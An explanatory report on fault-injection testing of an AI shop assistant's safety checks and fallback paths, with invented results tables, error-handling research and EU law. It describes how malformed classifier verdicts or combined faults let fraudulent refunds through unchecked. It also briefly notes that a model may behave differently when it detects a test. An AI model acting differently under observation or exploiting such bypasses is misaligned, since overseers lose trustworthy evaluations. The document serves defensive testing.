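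Developers sometimes leave an error handler empty because they think the error is impossible. A comment in one database's code said an error would never happen, but a number that grew too large could cause it. Yuan and colleagues wrote a program to find such mistakes, ran it on its own code and found five empty error handlers.

The 92% figure draws heavily on one database, HBase, which accounted for 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures. The sample also contained only failures, so it does not show how often error handling works.

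Later studies support the general finding but not the exact percentage. Liu, Lu and colleagues examined 112 severe incidents that software bugs caused in Microsoft's Azure cloud over six months of 2018. According to a summary of *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), 31% involved problems in detecting or handling errors. Of the faulty handlers, 35% ignored the error, 35% overreacted and 30% had bugs of their own. Azure already used fault injection in testing, which may partly explain the lower share.

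In *Understanding Exception-Related Bugs in Large-Scale Cloud Systems*, Chen, Dou and colleagues studied 210 bugs in six systems, including four from the 2014 sample. They selected only error-handling bugs, so they could not check the 92% figure. But they found that testers could trigger 40% of the bugs by simulating a condition such as a network error while the system was in a simple state.

An AI gateway has the same kind of error-handling code as these systems, though none of them was an AI product. The shop's mistakes, such as sending a message to the model after the input check times out, are much like those in the 2014 sample.

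### Causing faults on a test system

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault and observing what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to study by waiting for them to happen on a live system.

Some companies inject faults into live services, a practice called chaos engineering. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, shuts down servers at random to check that the system replaces them. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes the method as stating how the system should cope with faults, then injecting them to check whether it does.

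The shop should test on a copy of the service with the same settings and no access to real payments, because switching off a safety check in the live service would put real customers at risk. The team should write down the expected result before each test. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a check that stops programmers from sending confidential data to AI coding tools, has an unusually clear specification. It blocks the prompt if its classifier takes more than ten seconds, returns an unreadable reply or an unknown verdict, or cannot be reached. A tester can turn each of these conditions into a pass-or-fail test.

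The shop could start with four faults:

- Switch off the input check. The assistant should still give opening hours and delivery times but hold every refund.
- Delay the check, first to just under its time limit and then to just over it. Refunds should go through in the first case and wait in the second.
- Replace the verdict with a blank, half a word or two labels at once. The gateway should treat all three as no verdict.
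- Fill the clerk's queue with invented cases. New refunds should stay pending, and a safety complaint should still reach the clerk quickly.

With each fault in place, the team runs its ordinary safety tests, including harmless questions, harmful requests and attempts to get fraudulent refunds. Then it removes the fault and confirms that the system returns to normal.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can delay a call, make it time out, return a malformed reply or report a rate-limit error. The tool injects these faults where components connect, so developers don't have to change the application's main logic. It also marks each injected fault in the record of the run, so testers can confirm that the fault occurred. Testers should keep this mark out of the model's input, because signs of a test might change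 the model's behavior.

The length of a fault matters too. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* uses permanent, temporary and intermittent faults. An alarm that triggers only after five minutes of continuous failure could miss an intermittent fault. The study also matched its mix of faults to incidents from 1,774 public software projects. A realistic mix is suitable for estimating reliability, but a security test also has to include rare faults that an attacker could cause.

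A team comparing two versions of a system should give both the same tasks and matching faults, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does. Its tests set the chance of a fault at each step, so faults are more likely in longer tasks. With a 10% chance per step, a five-step task has a 41% chance of at least one fault.

The same approach can show whether a repair works. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded agents' tool responses, then repeated each run with one response changed. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using a wrong result. Adding retries raised the weakest agent's success rate after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. No repair they tried helped much with out-of-date data, where that agent succeeded in only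 three or four cases out of ten.

Random fault injection will still miss some error handlers. Hadoop, the project behind two of the systems in the 2014 study, had its own tool for injecting errors, but it had not caught the failures in the sample. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from each error handler and working backwards to a test that reaches it. The shop can search its gateway's code for every place that catches an error, review each one, and make sure at least one test runs it.

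Starting a service was needed to trigger 58% of the failures, and a configuration change was needed for 23%. The shop should therefore also test what happens to messages while a check is restarting or loading new settings.

### Measuring each degraded mode separately

A single safety score can hide a dangerous degraded mode. Suppose the shop makes 300 attempts to obtain fraudulent refunds in each of six states and gets these invented results:

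| State of the test system | Fraudulent refunds paid | Messages that reached the model unchecked | Unchecked messages according to the log | Time until staff noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0% | 0% | Not applicable |
| Input check off | 0 | 100% | 100% | 4 minutes |
| Half of input checks time out | 1 | 50% | 50% | 3 hours |
| Input check returns a malformed verdict | 27 | 100% | 0% | Not within 8 hours |
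| Clerk's queue full | 2 | 0% | 0% | 25 minutes |
| Input check off and clerk's queue full | 41 | 100% | 100% | 4 minutes |

Over all 1,800 attempts, the shop paid 4% of the fraudulent refunds. An attacker who can choose the state would succeed 9% of the time with a malformed verdict and nearly 14% of the time with the pair of faults, so the shop should judge the system by the rate in its worst state.

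The malformed verdict also shows why testers need their own count of unchecked messages. The gateway recorded each bad verdict as a pass, so the log showed no faults and the refund tool read the check as complete. Making the gateway accept only exact labels fixes this. The team can find this kind of error by comparing the number of faults it injected with the number in the log.

The time until staff notice determines how many customers a fault affects:

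unchecked messages = messages per hour × share unchecked × hours until someone notices

At 10,000 messages a day, the shop handles about 417 an hour. If half of them reach the model unchecked for three hours, that makes about 625 messages. To get a realistic response time, the team can send the test system's alarms to the staff on duty without telling them when the test will run. A manager should know about the test so that nobody shuts down the live service by mistake.

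The shop should also count how many honest customers get an answer or a refund in each state. Otherwise, a system that refused everyone would get a perfect score.

### Testing pairs of faults

In the table, neither turning off the input check nor filling the queue causes extra fraud by itself. With the check off, the refund tool sends every refund to the clerk. If the queue is also full, an old rule pays any refund that the tool can't add to it. The fix is to leave those refunds pending, but a team that tested only one fault at a time would not find the rule.

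In the 2014 study, 77% of the 198 failures needed more than one event, and 90% needed no more than three. The order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that involved several. These events included ordinary actions such as writing a file, so the figures don't measure how often two faults combine, but they are a good reason to test combinations of events.

Ten faults make 45 pairs, or 90 if the team tests both orders. At 300 attempts each, testing all 90 would take 27,000 attempts. The team can use its list of fallback paths to find pairs in which the second fault removes a protection that the system relies on after the first, and start with those. It should also include pairs of faults that rarely occur together by accident.

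### When one score mixes two models

A fallback can cause a test to mix the results of two models. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 manipulation attempts. The main model handles 900 and wrongly approves nine, or 1%. It refuses the other 100, which go to a fallback model that wrongly approves ten, or 10%. The combined rate is 1.9%, which is neither model's error rate, and it would change if the supplier adjusted its classifiers and fewer requests fell back.

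Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) program for testing AI models, keeps the information needed to separate the two results. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that, for Claude models, Inspect records both the model the tester requested and the one that answered. Inspect also counts the fallbacks in each test case, including replies that go straight to the fallback model because of an earlier refusal.

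With the fallback turned off, a refusal typically scores zero, the same as a failed attempt, so a test of hacking skill could make a capable model look incapable. Inspect can treat refusals as errors instead. By default the first error stops the whole evaluation, so UK AISI advises combining this option with a setting that keeps the evaluation running. Testers who need to know why the first model refused should also do a run without the fallback, because the reason is missing when a second model answers.

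The test has to reach the model by the same route as the live system. When Claude runs through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, Inspect ignores the fallback setting and gives a warning. The model that grades the answers can also refuse, so the team should count its refusals separately.

### What a clean result means

Suppose the team makes 300 random attempts in one degraded mode and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is:

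(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a fallback path failed on 1% of attempts, a team would have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent attempts. A team that sees none in 300 can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1% for attempts like those it tested. When no attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

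The result applies only to the mode the team tested. If it spread the 300 attempts evenly over ten modes, each would get 30, and the limit for each mode would be nearly 10%. If one attempt succeeds and the team repairs the cause, it should run the whole set again, because dropping that attempt and counting the other 299 as clean would give a false result.

Random trials also provide little evidence about inputs that an attacker chooses. Suppose one message in 100,000 makes the input check fail and lets a refund through. A test with 300 random messages has only a 0.3% chance of including such a message, but an attacker who finds one can send it every day.

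Skilled testers with full knowledge of the fallback paths should get time to search for inputs that exploit them. If they find nothing in two weeks, the team should report how long they searched and what access they had, because finding nothing doesn't establish a percentage confidence that no such inputs exist. A fixed rule, such as paying refunds only after a completed check, is easier to verify because the team can test it with every kind of verdict the check can return.

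### Fail-safe tests and European law

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, gives assessors a more formal set of tests. It distinguishes between fault tolerance, in which a system keeps its basic functions, and a fail-safe state, in which it is safe but no longer works. Developers have to decide how the system should respond to each fault and record that response in a table.

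Testers then trigger each fault-detection mechanism and confirm that the planned response follows. They also test cases in which the system should first keep working and then stop. Before the system goes into use, they must test the complete installation against every malfunction trigger the developers consider relevant.

The catalogue also requires limits on how quickly the response must start and how much damage is acceptable while the system changes to a fail-safe state. The shop might require the refund tool to hold payments within one second of a failed check and issue no fraudulent refunds in the meantime. Setting these limits before the test prevents the team from adjusting them to fit the results.

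Poretschkin and colleagues require documentation that complementary safety measures are unlikely to fail together. Test results for pairs of faults can supply some of this evidence. The catalogue's fail-safe tests cover accidents and foreseeable misuse, but most of its material on attacks is in a separate part. An assessor should therefore make sure the list of triggers includes every fault that an outsider can cause.

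The EU's AI Act is less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Developers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup plan is optional. The article separately requires resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system behaves, so a backup that an attacker could misuse might itself cause legal problems.

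Article 15 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union set its start date as 2 December 2027 for systems with high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Most systems already in use on those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. The shop's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but the same tests would still protect the shop's money.

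### Accepting or rejecting a system

An assessor should reject a system that takes a harmful, irreversible action without a completed safety check in any tested state. To accept it, the assessor should also have evidence for each of these points:

- The team has a current list of fallback paths, with an expected result for each fault.
- It has caused every listed fault, and the most dangerous pairs, since the last change to a model, a safety check or the gateway.
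- Each degraded mode meets limits that the team set before testing, and the team reports the number of attempts in each mode.
- The system's own count of unchecked requests matches the testers' count.
- Staff noticed each fault within the time limit, and the system returned to normal afterwards.
- The log shows which model wrote each reply, and every fallback model passed the safety tests by itself.
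- Skilled testers searched for inputs that cause faults, and the team repaired and retested what they found.
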